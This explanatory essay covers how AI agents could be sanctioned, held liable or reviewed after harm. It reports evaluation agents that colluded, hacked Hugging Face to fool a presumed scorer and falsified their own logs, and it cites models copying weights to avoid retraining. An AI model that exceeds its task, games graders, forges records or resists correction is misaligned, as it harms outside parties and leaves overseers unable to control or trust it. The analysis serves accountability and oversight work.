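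- **Protection**: the sanction keeps the offender from doing the same harm again.

Among the reasons for a sanction, only desert clearly requires a target that can suffer, or at least lose something that matters to it. Deterrence requires an agent that anticipates consequences and adjusts its plans, and correction requires a tendency that someone can change. Protection requires nothing of the target, so it can justify disconnecting even a dangerous boiler.

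| Measure | Desert | Deterrence | Correction | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model | Not if the model loses nothing that matters to it | Only if the model anticipates retraining and acts to avoid it | Yes, if the tendency disappears and stays away | Yes, wherever the new version replaces the old |
| Restricting the agent, for example by removing its email account | The same doubt | Only if it anticipates the loss and needs the account for its goals | No, because the tendency remains | Yes, while the restriction holds |
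| Withdrawing the model | The same doubt | Only if it anticipates withdrawal and has goals that withdrawal would frustrate | No | Yes, if nobody keeps running a copy |

The next tenant needs protection urgently, and the property company can provide it within minutes by having a person approve every letter. This is much quicker than retraining and doesn't depend on any theory of responsibility, so the complaint handler should recommend it before the investigation ends.

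Joel Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, draw similar distinctions in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They add that a sanction on an AI might satisfy a human need for justice after a harm. That would benefit the tenant, but it wouldn't show that the model deserved the sanction. This purpose is also the easiest to abuse, because a company could stage the "dismissal" of a model to appease an angry customer. A sanction could give the model what it deserves only if it mattered to the model as well as to the tenant.

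### Whether retraining corrects the offender or replaces it

When a human rent collector reforms after writing a letter with false threats, he usually comes to understand what was wrong with it, and he is still the person who wrote it. If a model wrote the letter, retraining can adjust its weights to make false threats less likely without the model considering any reason against them. The instance that wrote the letter has also finished running, so retraining affects only later instances.

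Whether a retrained model is still the same model depends partly on how much it has changed. Suppose that after retraining, the model makes false threats to 3 tenants in 100 instead of 62, but behaves much as before on unrelated tasks. We would naturally say that the developer had corrected the model. Training a successor from scratch would be more like dismissing one clerk and hiring another. Many updates fall between these cases, and no particular number of changed answers makes the result a different model.

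Which description is right matters for desert but not for protection, because an offender that no longer exists can't receive what it deserves. Correction also requires more than a low count on the original case, so the developer should repeat the blocked-outlet test from the reruns.

The prospect of retraining might influence how a model behaves. Arbel and colleagues explain that an agent with goals has a reason to resist changes to them, because it foresees that it won't achieve its present goals if it stops having them. They cite an Anthropic study in which models tried to copy their own weights elsewhere to avoid retraining. Such a model might avoid misconduct so that it isn't retrained, or it might hide its misconduct.

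A withdrawn model whose weights are preserved is more like a suspended employee than a dead one, because it can be brought back. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because models may misbehave to avoid being shut down. If the agent doesn't care about the weights, though, it won't be reassured by their preservation or threatened by their deletion.

### When a sanction deters

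Whether deterrence works depends partly on arithmetic. Let G be what the agent gains from misconduct, S the size of the sanction and p the chance of being caught. If the agent keeps the gain even when caught, misconduct is worth G − pS to it on average. Deterrence therefore requires

pS > G.

If G is 100, S is 500 and p is 0.4, the expected sanction is 200, and misconduct doesn't pay.

A human who is caught usually can't avoid the sanction by becoming somebody else. An AI agent might copy itself, get new credentials and carry on, much as the owners of a "phoenix company" abandon its debts and start again under another name. Let q be the chance that an agent escapes in this way after being caught. The sanction then reaches it with probability p(1 − q), so deterrence requires

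p(1 − q)S > G.

When q is 0.6, the expected sanction falls from 200 to 80, so the agent expects to gain more from misconduct than it loses. The table also shows two ways to restore deterrence, and what happens if the agent has too little to lose.

| Situation, with G = 100 | p | q | S | Expected sanction | Enough to deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't escape | 0.4 | 0 | 500 | 200 | Yes |
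| It often escapes under a new identity | 0.4 | 0.6 | 500 | 80 | No |
| It often escapes, but the sanction is larger | 0.4 | 0.6 | 700 | 112 | Yes |
| It often escapes, but detection is better | 0.6 | 0.6 | 500 | 120 | Yes |
| It can't escape, but has only 200 to lose | 0.4 | 0 | 200 | 80 | No |

In the original example, deterrence fails once q reaches 0.5. If an agent could always escape, no sanction would be large enough. A model that recognises a test may also behave well during it only because it expects p to be higher than usual.

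The calculation assumes that the agent's goals give it a reason to avoid S. A £500 fine won't deter a rent agent whose only goal is to meet the arrears target, unless paying the fine makes the target harder to meet. S must also fall on something covered by the acting agent's goals, which is why the law would need thick identity. A penalty on next month's instances won't deter an instance whose only goal is to finish its own task.

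A sanction can change an agent's behavior even if the agent feels no fear. Arbel and colleagues point out that even *E. coli* bacteria change course in response to nearby nutrients and toxins. The researchers expect capable AI agents to respond to legal penalties as they already respond to slow hardware or a missing software tool, by finding another way. Their online simulation lets visitors change the legal consequences of an act and watch language models adapt. The model in a simulation is certain to read about the penalty, but a deployed agent may never learn of it or may not believe that anyone will enforce it.

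The agent also needs control over what it does. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) discusses three conditions for holding an agent responsible, from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit: the agent faces a morally significant choice, it can judge the options, and it has the control needed to choose between them. Dai argues that AI systems fail to meet this standard because even a complex representation of moral judgements doesn't give a system the power to act on them. The rent agent might judge a payment plan to be better but lack permission to offer one. In that case, a heavier sanction would not produce payment plans, though changing the agent's permissions might.

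### Ships and damages funds

If an agent needs something to lose, the law could provide it. Leibo and colleagues take this idea from maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and hear a case against the ship itself. The rule exists because ships can do great harm while their owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies, not because anyone thinks ships are conscious. If the owners don't come to court and settle the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the victim.

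Leibo and colleagues would extend this to AI agents with no identifiable owner. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it harmed someone, a court could seize its operating money or "arrest" its software.

Unlike a ship, software can be in two places at once, so a court that seizes one copy may leave another running. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest that the court seize the agent's registration, its right to operate as an economic actor. Providers of powerful models would refuse to serve an unregistered agent, and other agents would refuse to deal with it. Leibo and colleagues compare this to medieval outlawry, under which a court withdrew the law's protection from an offender. The sanction works only if most providers cooperate, and it is weaker against an agent that can run on an open model on its own hardware.

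For agents that do have an owner, Leibo and colleagues borrow from Roman law. A Roman slave owner could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to do business with, and the owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. A "digital peculium" would be money or insurance that an AI agent must have to cover damage it may cause. The tenant could then claim the cost of her loan without proving that a particular manager was at fault.

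The fund compensates victims whether or not the agent cares about money, but it also limits what they can recover. Suppose the rent agent's fund holds £5,000 and 12 tenants each lose £800. Their claims total £9,600, so if they share the fund equally, each gets about £417. Insurance could cover the rest, but if the premium didn't rise with bad conduct, the property company would have less reason to supervise the agent.

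### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a more ambitious arrangement, the algorithmic corporation, which would have identifiable human owners and AI managers. It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

The owner would give an AI manager a secret digital key. Anything the manager did with the key would legally be an act of the corporation. The manager could also issue limited permissions to other AIs, so that one could view network settings but not change them and another could spend up to $100. A public registry would let a bank or a customer check a permission within a fraction of a second. If an AI used a valid permission to do harm, the corporation couldn't argue in its defence that a sub-agent had exceeded its instructions, because the law wouldn't recognise sub-agents.

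Arbel and colleagues expect damages to affect behaviour because of what they call the *resource constraint thesis*. Whatever an AI wants to achieve, it needs computing power, and usually money and energy too. If it can hold these only through a corporation, a judgment for damages makes its goals harder to reach. The corporation's managers would then have reason to take precautions, and to give important permissions only to AIs that share their goals. Corporations that gave these permissions to AIs with different goals would tend to lose their assets and disappear.

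In the rent case, the corporation would pay the tenant from its account, leaving the managing AI less to spend on its goals. But the money ultimately belongs to human owners, who could take it out as dividends and close the corporation. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that owners of a successful corporation might let its AIs use some assets for their own goals, as a kind of salary. Without some such arrangement, a fine might affect the owners but give the AI no reason to change its behavior.

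#### Shielded owners

Arbel and colleagues would by default limit the owners' liability to what they had invested, as in an ordinary company. They argue that extra liability achieves little where an owner had no practical way to prevent the harm. But Leibo and colleagues warn that if owners can plead that they neither controlled nor foresaw an AI's decisions, they keep the benefits while outsiders bear the risk. With an algorithmic corporation, the tenant would at least know who the owners were, and a court could still hold them liable for harm they ordered or negligently caused. But a careful owner could also put risky work into a separate entity and lose no more than they had invested in it.

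#### Thin assets

A corporation can have too little money to pay for the harm it does. Arbel and colleagues point to *veil piercing*, by which courts can already make owners pay when a company is badly underfunded or hides a fraud. They also expect customers to avoid corporations that could not cover a loss. Customers' caution does little for a pedestrian struck by an AI-driven vehicle, who never chose to deal with its operator. Partly for this reason, they think the law should eventually require AIs that act in public to do so through registered corporations. A compulsory minimum fund would also help, provided it grew with the harm an agent could do. Having few assets can also make misconduct worthwhile for an agent that has no chance of escape, as the last row of the deterrence table shows.

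#### Growing AI power

Property gives an AI something to lose, but also gives it power. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has called for a ban on businesses run by algorithms, arguing that they would mostly be useful for crime. An AI might also behave well only until it had enough resources to stop obeying. Arbel and colleagues answer that a misaligned AI would seek resources anyway, and that courts can at least see and confiscate what a registered corporation owns. They add that other corporations benefit from trade and order, so they would have an interest in stopping a rogue one.

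One reply to the worry that AIs might come to control much of the economy is that the gains from automation will go to someone anyway, perhaps a few technology companies. Humans could tax AI-run corporations, distribute the revenue and forbid AI operations in critical sectors. These answers depend on voters and legislators keeping control of the rules, which would be harder if wealthy AI-run corporations gained as much political influence as some human-run ones have.

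### Legal bars and the Pope's argument

Several US states have moved against AI personhood. Idaho barred it in 2022, in a statute that also denies personhood to animals, objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah prohibited its government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood in 2024. A 2025 Ohio bill proposed to declare AI systems non-sentient and deny them personhood. The European Parliament, by contrast, suggested in 2017 studying a status of "electronic persons" for some robots, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 created no such status.

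These state laws would be a serious obstacle to making an ownerless agent a defendant. They don't stop anyone from retraining, restricting or withdrawing a model, or from requiring a company to keep a fund against the damage its agents cause. Their effect on an algorithmic corporation is less clear, because the legal person would be the corporation and not the AIs running it. Ordinary company law can be an obstacle too. Delaware, for example, requires a corporation's directors to be human. But Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that govern themselves partly through software.

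Pope Leo XIV made a moral case against AI personhood on 30 October 2026, in a speech to a Pontifical Academy for Life meeting. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* reported his warning that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. AFPBB News' *ローマ教皇、AIに法的人格や権利を与えるべきではないと主張「機械は人間ではない」* (2026) reported his view that the people who develop AI agents must clearly bear responsibility for what the agents do. InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) used its headline to report his position that machines are instruments, not persons. *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026) quotes him on people's responsibility to guide, change and "when necessary, reject" applications of AI.

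His warning is strongest where a new legal person would take over a debt that a human ought to pay. If the rent agent were a separate defendant with £5,000, the property company might argue that the tenants should recover money only from the agent. A law could prevent this by drawing on the agent's fund first and leaving the company liable for the rest.

The argument is harder to apply to an agent that outlives its owner, because there may be no living person whose responsibility the agent's personhood could obscure. Leibo and colleagues considered forbidding agents without a human or corporate sponsor, but thought this insufficient because sponsors die, disappear or hide. However, a provider could require each agent's sponsor to renew a registration every year, and cut off the agent if the sponsor didn't. This would protect the public from most ownerless agents without making any of them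 a person, but not from those running on hardware that no provider controls.

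## Reviewing an incident

Retraining a model, or paying a tenant from the model's damages fund, does little to protect the next tenant if nobody knows why the last one got a false threat. Someone has to find the cause, and repairing the system before then can destroy the evidence. For example, the property company might respond to the complaint by switching to a newer model and clearing the agent's notes.

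### The order of work

1. Preserve the evidence on the first day. Stop any automatic deletion, then copy the logs, the whole conversation, the instructions, the tenant's file as it stood, the agent's permissions and the exact model version. If a provider hosts the model, ask it to keep that version available. The agent can lose its email account straight away, but nobody should delete or update it yet.
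2. Rebuild the sequence of events, relying where possible on records that the agent could not alter. The mail server shows when the letter went out, and the tenancy database shows who last edited the file.
3. Reproduce the behaviour with the rerun test.
4. Ask whether the act reflects the model's own dispositions, whether the model can give reasons that stand up to checking, and whether a sanction would change what this model or its successors do.
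5. List the human decisions that made the act possible. Someone set the arrears target, gave the agent an email account and let it send letters without approval. Failures to act belong on the list too, for example if a manager ignored an earlier complaint.
6. Recommend changes, and give each one an owner, a date and a test of whether it worked. Nobody can check whether a company has "improved oversight", but anyone can check whether a person approved every letter that mentioned legal action.

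The reruns come before the list of decisions because they help show which decisions mattered. If the threats fall sharply when the arrears target is removed, whoever set the target belongs near the top of the list.

### Fact-finding without blame

Aviation keeps this kind of work separate from assigning blame or liability. Under international rules, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents. In the United States, federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) crash investigation reports out of lawsuits for damages. Software engineers have a similar practice, the "blameless postmortem", in which they write an account of a failure and start by assuming that their colleagues acted reasonably on what they knew at the time.

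People talk more freely when the truth won't get them fired. A mechanic who expects dismissal has reason to hide a check he skipped, and the next aircraft may then leave the hangar with the same fault. Investigators also look beyond the last person to act, who tends to get the blame. Firing an engineer who wiped a database with one mistyped command leaves the command in place for her successor. Courts and employers can still decide separately who was at fault, and many versions of the practice make an exception for sabotage or recklessness.

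The same promise of leniency would give the rent agent no reason to report what happened, because it has no job or licence to lose. The agent may still give a false account, because training rewards models for satisfying graders, and a model that expects a grader to read its records may try to falsify them. Reviewers therefore need records that the agent can't write or alter.

The people who trained, tested and deployed the model have careers to lose, so they need the same protection as a mechanic when they speak candidly. Reviewers also have more reason to look beyond the last actor when that actor is a model, because a company loses little by blaming it. A blame-free review leaves out only the question of what the model, or anyone else, deserves. It can still conclude that a model is disposed to deceive, since knowing this helps to prevent the next false threat.

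### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string, the "flag", as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline, but hundreds of them cooperated to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

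Two reports on the incident came out on 26 August. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's own technical report also covers the company's response.

According to METR's investigation, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model,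 with reduced safeguards.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another during training | An OpenAI team noticed some of this |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to an internal service | On-call staff investigated an alert and let the evaluation continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the intrusion, closed the hole and let evaluations resume |
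| 8–9 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet | Nobody at OpenAI intervened |
| 10–13 July | Found exposed credentials and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | Broke further into OpenAI's systems | OpenAI investigated a new alert, connected the two incidents and went public |

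#### What the agents wanted

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the specified flaw gave no route to the flag. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to compute the flags directly. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had not set up any such scorer, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had already computed.

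The inference rests partly on what the agents were doing before the attack, when most of their joint projects aimed at deceiving the scorer. It also rests on their written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
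| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The labels overlap, but when the analysts had to pick one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. The researchers had no time to check these labels carefully, and they think the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI, by contrast, describes the agents as looking for solutions.

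Both accounts describe cheating, but they suggest different remedies. Hiding the solutions better would do little about agents that already have the flags and try to look honest. Telling agents truthfully how the scoring works and giving them a way to report a broken task might help more.

#### What the reviewers could not see

METR's team could not question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told the reviewers that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking the model away was a sensible way to protect the public, but it removed the best way to rerun the case. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping a sealed copy, with no tools or network connection, for investigators.

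OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed its seven questions with METR and could redact non-public information. The questions left out the company's safeguards, its own investigation and how the behaviour arose in training. The reviewers had about 80 transcripts at first and soon had about 285, a set that OpenAI later found to contain only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. On their third visit they finally had about 1,300, covering nearly all the agents involved, and they learned only then that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records.

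At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contain such falsifications. In some, the agent appears to run one command but actually runs another. The reviewers found only small, obvious tests, though they might have missed better forgeries. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two reports may describe different logs, so before relying on any record, a future reviewer should establish whether the agents could access it.

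Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the reviewers left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These AI analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. For example, one attacker submitted malicious code to Hugging Face labeled as diagnostics, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The reviewers saw no sign that the analysts lied, but could not rule it out.

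*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* also acknowledges that a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions during drafting and redaction, though the investigators stand by their conclusions. NTSB investigators have less need to worry about this because the board can subpoena evidence. A LessWrong commenter on the report wanted OpenAI to grant outsiders the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has, or legislators to consider requiring it. Anthropic has since agreed to somewhat wider access for METR's investigation of four incidents at Anthropic, including access to transcripts from outside the period in which they occurred.

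#### The model and the company

| Finding | Mainly concerns | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on | The model | METR's team |
| Agents risked failing their own tasks to help others | The model | METR's team |
| Agents falsified some of their own records | The model | METR's team |
| Training had rewarded probing of systems the model should have left alone | Both | OpenAI |
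| No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks | The company | OpenAI |
| On-call staff let the evaluation continue after the June alert | The company | OpenAI |
| Evaluations resumed before the leaders responsible for incident response understood the message board | The company | OpenAI |

The independent evidence is therefore mostly about the model, and the public depends largely on OpenAI for information about the company's own failings. OpenAI did disclose a good deal that reflected badly on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the June decision, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stressed that the company learned of the break-in only a week after it happened.

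There is good evidence that the model was disposed to probe out of bounds. OpenAI found that this behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. The tendency also depended on the situation. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, and agents with more room to reason were more likely to take part. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products cut the tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. A careful reviewer would say that the model breaks into other people's systems when it is stuck on an impossible task, has plenty of room to reason and lacks the usual safeguards.

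The agents' reasoning shows that they could treat some moral considerations as reasons. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), and the first agent dropped the plan. But both were using a hacked system at the time. One agent weighed up the attack and reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

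Nobody could sanction these agents, because they had stopped running by the time OpenAI locked the model away. The company's remedies mostly concern people and procedures. Under its new rules, staff who receive a serious alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default from June, when staff let the evaluation keep running because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. An outside reviewer could test this estimate by running the July transcripts through the monitor, and could run ordinary transcripts to see how often the monitor raises false alarms.

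### Mapping who is responsible for what

Even a good list of findings can end in an argument about who was "responsible" for the whole affair. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, break the question into smaller claims of the form "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor can be an AI system, an individual or an institution. The claim can also have four different senses, which they adapt from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart:

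- **Causal responsibility**: A was a cause of O, though not necessarily the only or most important one.
- **Role responsibility**: O falls under the tasks or duties that come with A's role.
- **Legal liability**: A is open to legal sanction for O.
- **Moral responsibility**: O is attributable to A, or A is open to moral sanction for it, which is Watson's distinction between attributability and accountability.

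Porter and colleagues suggest identifying causes by asking whether something was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the result. They apply this method to a fictional accident in which a crewless ship steered by AI collides with a crewed ship, killing someone.

Suppose, to fill in such a case, that the steering software failed to recognise the other ship at dusk, the developer had tested it only in daylight, and the remote operator was watching five ships at once because the owner had cut staff. The software's mistake alone would not have caused the collision if the operator had stepped in. The mistake and the operator's inaction were enough together, so both were causes. A reviewer can then map each event separately:

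| Occurrence | Actor | Responsibility to examine |
|---|---|---|
| The software misses the other ship | AI system | Causal, and role in the sense of an assigned task |
| Nobody tests the software at dusk | Developer | Causal, role, moral and perhaps legal |
| Nobody takes over the steering | Operator | Causal, and role if the task was achievable |
| One person has to watch five ships | Owner | Causal, role, moral and perhaps legal |

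The graphical notation links such claims in a network, so that a reader can trace the death back through several decisions. The method also tests whether a role was reasonable, meaning that its duties were clear, suited to the context, achievable with the available support and compatible with the actor's other duties. If nobody could have watched five ships safely, the reviewer should look at whoever assigned the job before criticising the operator.

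The same approach would treat OpenAI's June decision, the restart on 7 July and the break-in at Hugging Face as separate occurrences. The on-call staff's decision was plausibly one cause of the break-in, but whether they failed in their role depends on what they had been instructed to do about agents that cooperate without permission.

In this scheme an AI system can be a cause and have tasks, but it can't bear moral or legal responsibility. Porter and colleagues assume this because they consider AI systems "non-voluntary actors" that cannot choose to act otherwise. A reviewer who shares the assumption will never attribute an act to a model, whatever the reruns show. It would be better to leave the entry for the model's responsibility open and fill it in from the evidence, and the rest of the map doesn't depend on this assumption.

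### Deadlines for reporting

Some incidents can't wait for a finished review, because the law requires an early report to the authorities.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
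| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers | "Without undue delay"; the EU's voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Providers | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

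The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, for most uses until December 2027 at the latest.

These duties cover only serious events. SB 53 applies to catastrophic harm, to deaths or injuries that result from stolen weights or loss of control, and to a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so the provision on deception is the most likely to apply. The agents did try to deceive an automated grader, but it is debatable whether that counts as deceiving the developer. The law also excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking.

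A deadline that starts at discovery also does little to speed up a company that is slow to notice an incident. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and disclosed this the next day, within even a 72-hour limit. If the June alert had counted as the discovery of a reportable incident, a 15-day limit would have expired on 12 July, in the middle of the break-in.

The rent letter would probably not trigger any of these duties. It caused no death, injury or catastrophe, and an agent that chases overdue rent doesn't clearly fall into one of the EU's high-risk categories. If the property company's own rules don't require a review, the company might hold one only if the tenant complains.

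## Deciding who owes an explanation, and to whom

The people reviewing the rent letter report to the property company's managers, so they could find every cause without the tenant hearing about any of them. She wants to know why she got a threat when her file said she had been in hospital. The agent can offer only a hypothesis about its own reasons, so some person has to owe her an explanation if she is to get a better answer.

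### The claims of the people affected

Discussions of explainable AI usually start with the person using the system. Since Aristotle, philosophers have held that people are responsible for an act only if they control it and know what they are doing. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, points out that the kinds of ignorance Aristotle listed include ignorance of one's instrument. A judge who relies on a program's prediction that a prisoner will reoffend, without knowing how the program reached it, is ignorant in this way, so she needs an explanation to act responsibly herself.

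Coeckelbergh argues that the prisoner gives her another, perhaps more important, reason to want an explanation. Responsibility is a relation between an agent who acts and a "patient" whom the act affects, and the patient can reasonably ask "Why?" If he cannot ask, somebody else can ask for him.

On this view, technical explainability helps people meet their own duty to explain. A tool that shows which factors moved the program's estimate can help the judge prepare her answer, but she still has to give it. She owes the prisoner an explanation because of what she did to him, so his claim is just as strong when the program's estimate can't be explained. If she can't give him an explanation, that is a reason not to rely on the program. Coeckelbergh suggests that society should reconsider highly automated systems, such as high-frequency trading, in which it is always too late to ask "Why?"

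He doesn't defend his assumption that only humans can be responsible, and his argument doesn't need one so strong. If the rent agent had reasons and could report them accurately, the tenant could learn why it chose a threat. But only the managers at the property company who let it write to tenants unsupervised could tell her why they did so.

The argument is less convincing for remote effects. Coeckelbergh mentions a trading algorithm that pushes up food prices. The algorithm's developer does not seem to owe an explanation to everyone who then pays more for bread. Being affected gives people a reason to ask for an explanation, but something else has to determine who must give one.

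### Answering without being at fault

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He calls this *strict moral answerability*. "Strict" is a legal term meaning that the person need not have been careless or malicious.

Kiener's main example, from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child despite taking every reasonable precaution. The driver could not have foreseen the accident, but he caused the death, and anyone who drives has an obligation to guard against hitting people. Kiener thinks the child's parents can therefore demand that the driver describe what happened, explain what care he took and acknowledge his part in it. A short answer may be enough, but he owes it even if they already know the facts,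 because they are entitled to hear them from him.

Strict answerability differs from strict liability in law, which can make people pay compensation even if they prove they took care. Under strict answerability, proof of care is a good answer and protects a driver from blame.

Kiener supports the view with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it. A father who can't take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, make it up to them some other way, or at least apologise. Similarly, the driver can no longer prevent the accident, so he should do the next best thing. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would add disrespect to the harm. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of how we judge such cases, but admits that the argument isn't conclusive.

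### What replaces control and foresight

On Shoemaker's account, the driver has nothing to answer for, because the accident does not reflect his judgement and gives him no reason to change how he drives. Shoemaker also objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) repeats Kiener's reply that this opportunity can come earlier. The driver couldn't react to this child in time, but he could respond beforehand to the reason not to kill anyone, by checking his brakes and keeping to a safe speed in case a child ran out.

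Responsibility therefore depends on a person's role, earlier chance to take precautions and causal contribution, whereas in other theories it depends on control and foresight. This approach suits AI agents, because people who delegate to them give up control over individual acts. A manager at the property company could not have foreseen one email among thousands, but she could have tested the agent and required a person to approve any letter that mentioned legal action.

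The difference matters most if the letter was a fluke, as in the version of the rent case where only 2 reruns in 100 produced a threat. On a judgement-based view, the tenant may have nobody to ask. On Kiener's view, the manager still owes her an answer, perhaps that the company tried the agent on 50 old cases and saw no threats. The tenant could reply that 50 was too few, because a problem that affects 2 per cent of letters has about a 36 per cent chance of being missed in 50 independent trials. Asking for an answer may therefore reveal that a manager who seemed blameless was at fault.

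A defender of Shoemaker could say that the driver is answerable only for his precautions, which do reflect his judgement, and owes the parents sympathy for the rest. This defence would change little in the rent case, because the tenant would mostly ask about precautions anyway, but it would matter if the manager refused to speak to her because an internal review had cleared everyone. Kiener can explain why being cleared doesn't end the duty to answer.

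### Whether too many people owe an answer

Kiener thinks software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers, safety consultants and the user each owe an answer for a crash involving a self-driving vehicle if they contributed to it, however slightly. He concludes that AI brings too much responsibility rather than too little. But someone with a single complaint does not want explanations from dozens of people.

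His conditions do set some limits. The obligation has to concern the kind of harm that occurred, so the property company's broadband provider does not have to answer for a false threat. Similarly, a trading firm does not have to answer to everyone who buys bread unless it was obliged to guard against higher food prices.

The person must also have helped cause the outcome. In one of Kiener's examples, a user's settings make a vehicle speed up and crash. A fault in an engineer's backup system would have caused the same acceleration if the settings had not. Only the user has to answer for the crash, because the fault in the backup never affected the vehicle. The engineer may still have to answer to her employer for the fault.

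Kiener suggests that contributors with more responsibility may have a stronger obligation to answer, and that it may be appropriate to ask them first. Contributors have to answer only if someone with a right to an answer asks. A company could therefore appoint one person to collect the answers and write to the tenant, as long as the tenant can still find out who set the arrears target and question that person.

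### Asking for reasons before blame

Baum and colleagues build strict answerability into a way of supervising AI agents. Checking every action of an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour would defeat the purpose of having the agent, but looking only at overall patterns may reveal harm too late. They propose *anticipatory oversight*, in which the human principal writes a *normative agenda* in advance, setting out what the agent is for, what it may do, what it should weigh and when it must consult a person. The principal later checks the agent's records against the agenda and revises the agenda.

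In one example, the head of a research group has an agent that manages her correspondence. The agent declines low-priority meetings, and over time this cuts a student off from supervision, though each refusal may look minor. The student can demand an answer even if nobody can reconstruct what the agent weighed. The useful question is whether the agenda and the checks were adequate for the group head's role as a supervisor, since she gave up control over individual refusals when she delegated them.

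The principal can reply in several ways, and the same replies are open to the property company:

| Reply | The student's lost supervision | The rent letter |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The refusals were right, because other commitments were more urgent | Not available, because the threat was false |
| Excuse | The refusals were wrong, but the principal could not reasonably have known about the gap in the agenda | The company tested the agent well and had no warning |
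| Exemption | Her role did not require her to guard against this harm | Hard to defend, because the company sent the letter in its own name |
| Denial | The agent did not cause the loss | Somebody else sent the email |
| Acknowledgement or apology | None of the other replies is true | The company admits its part |

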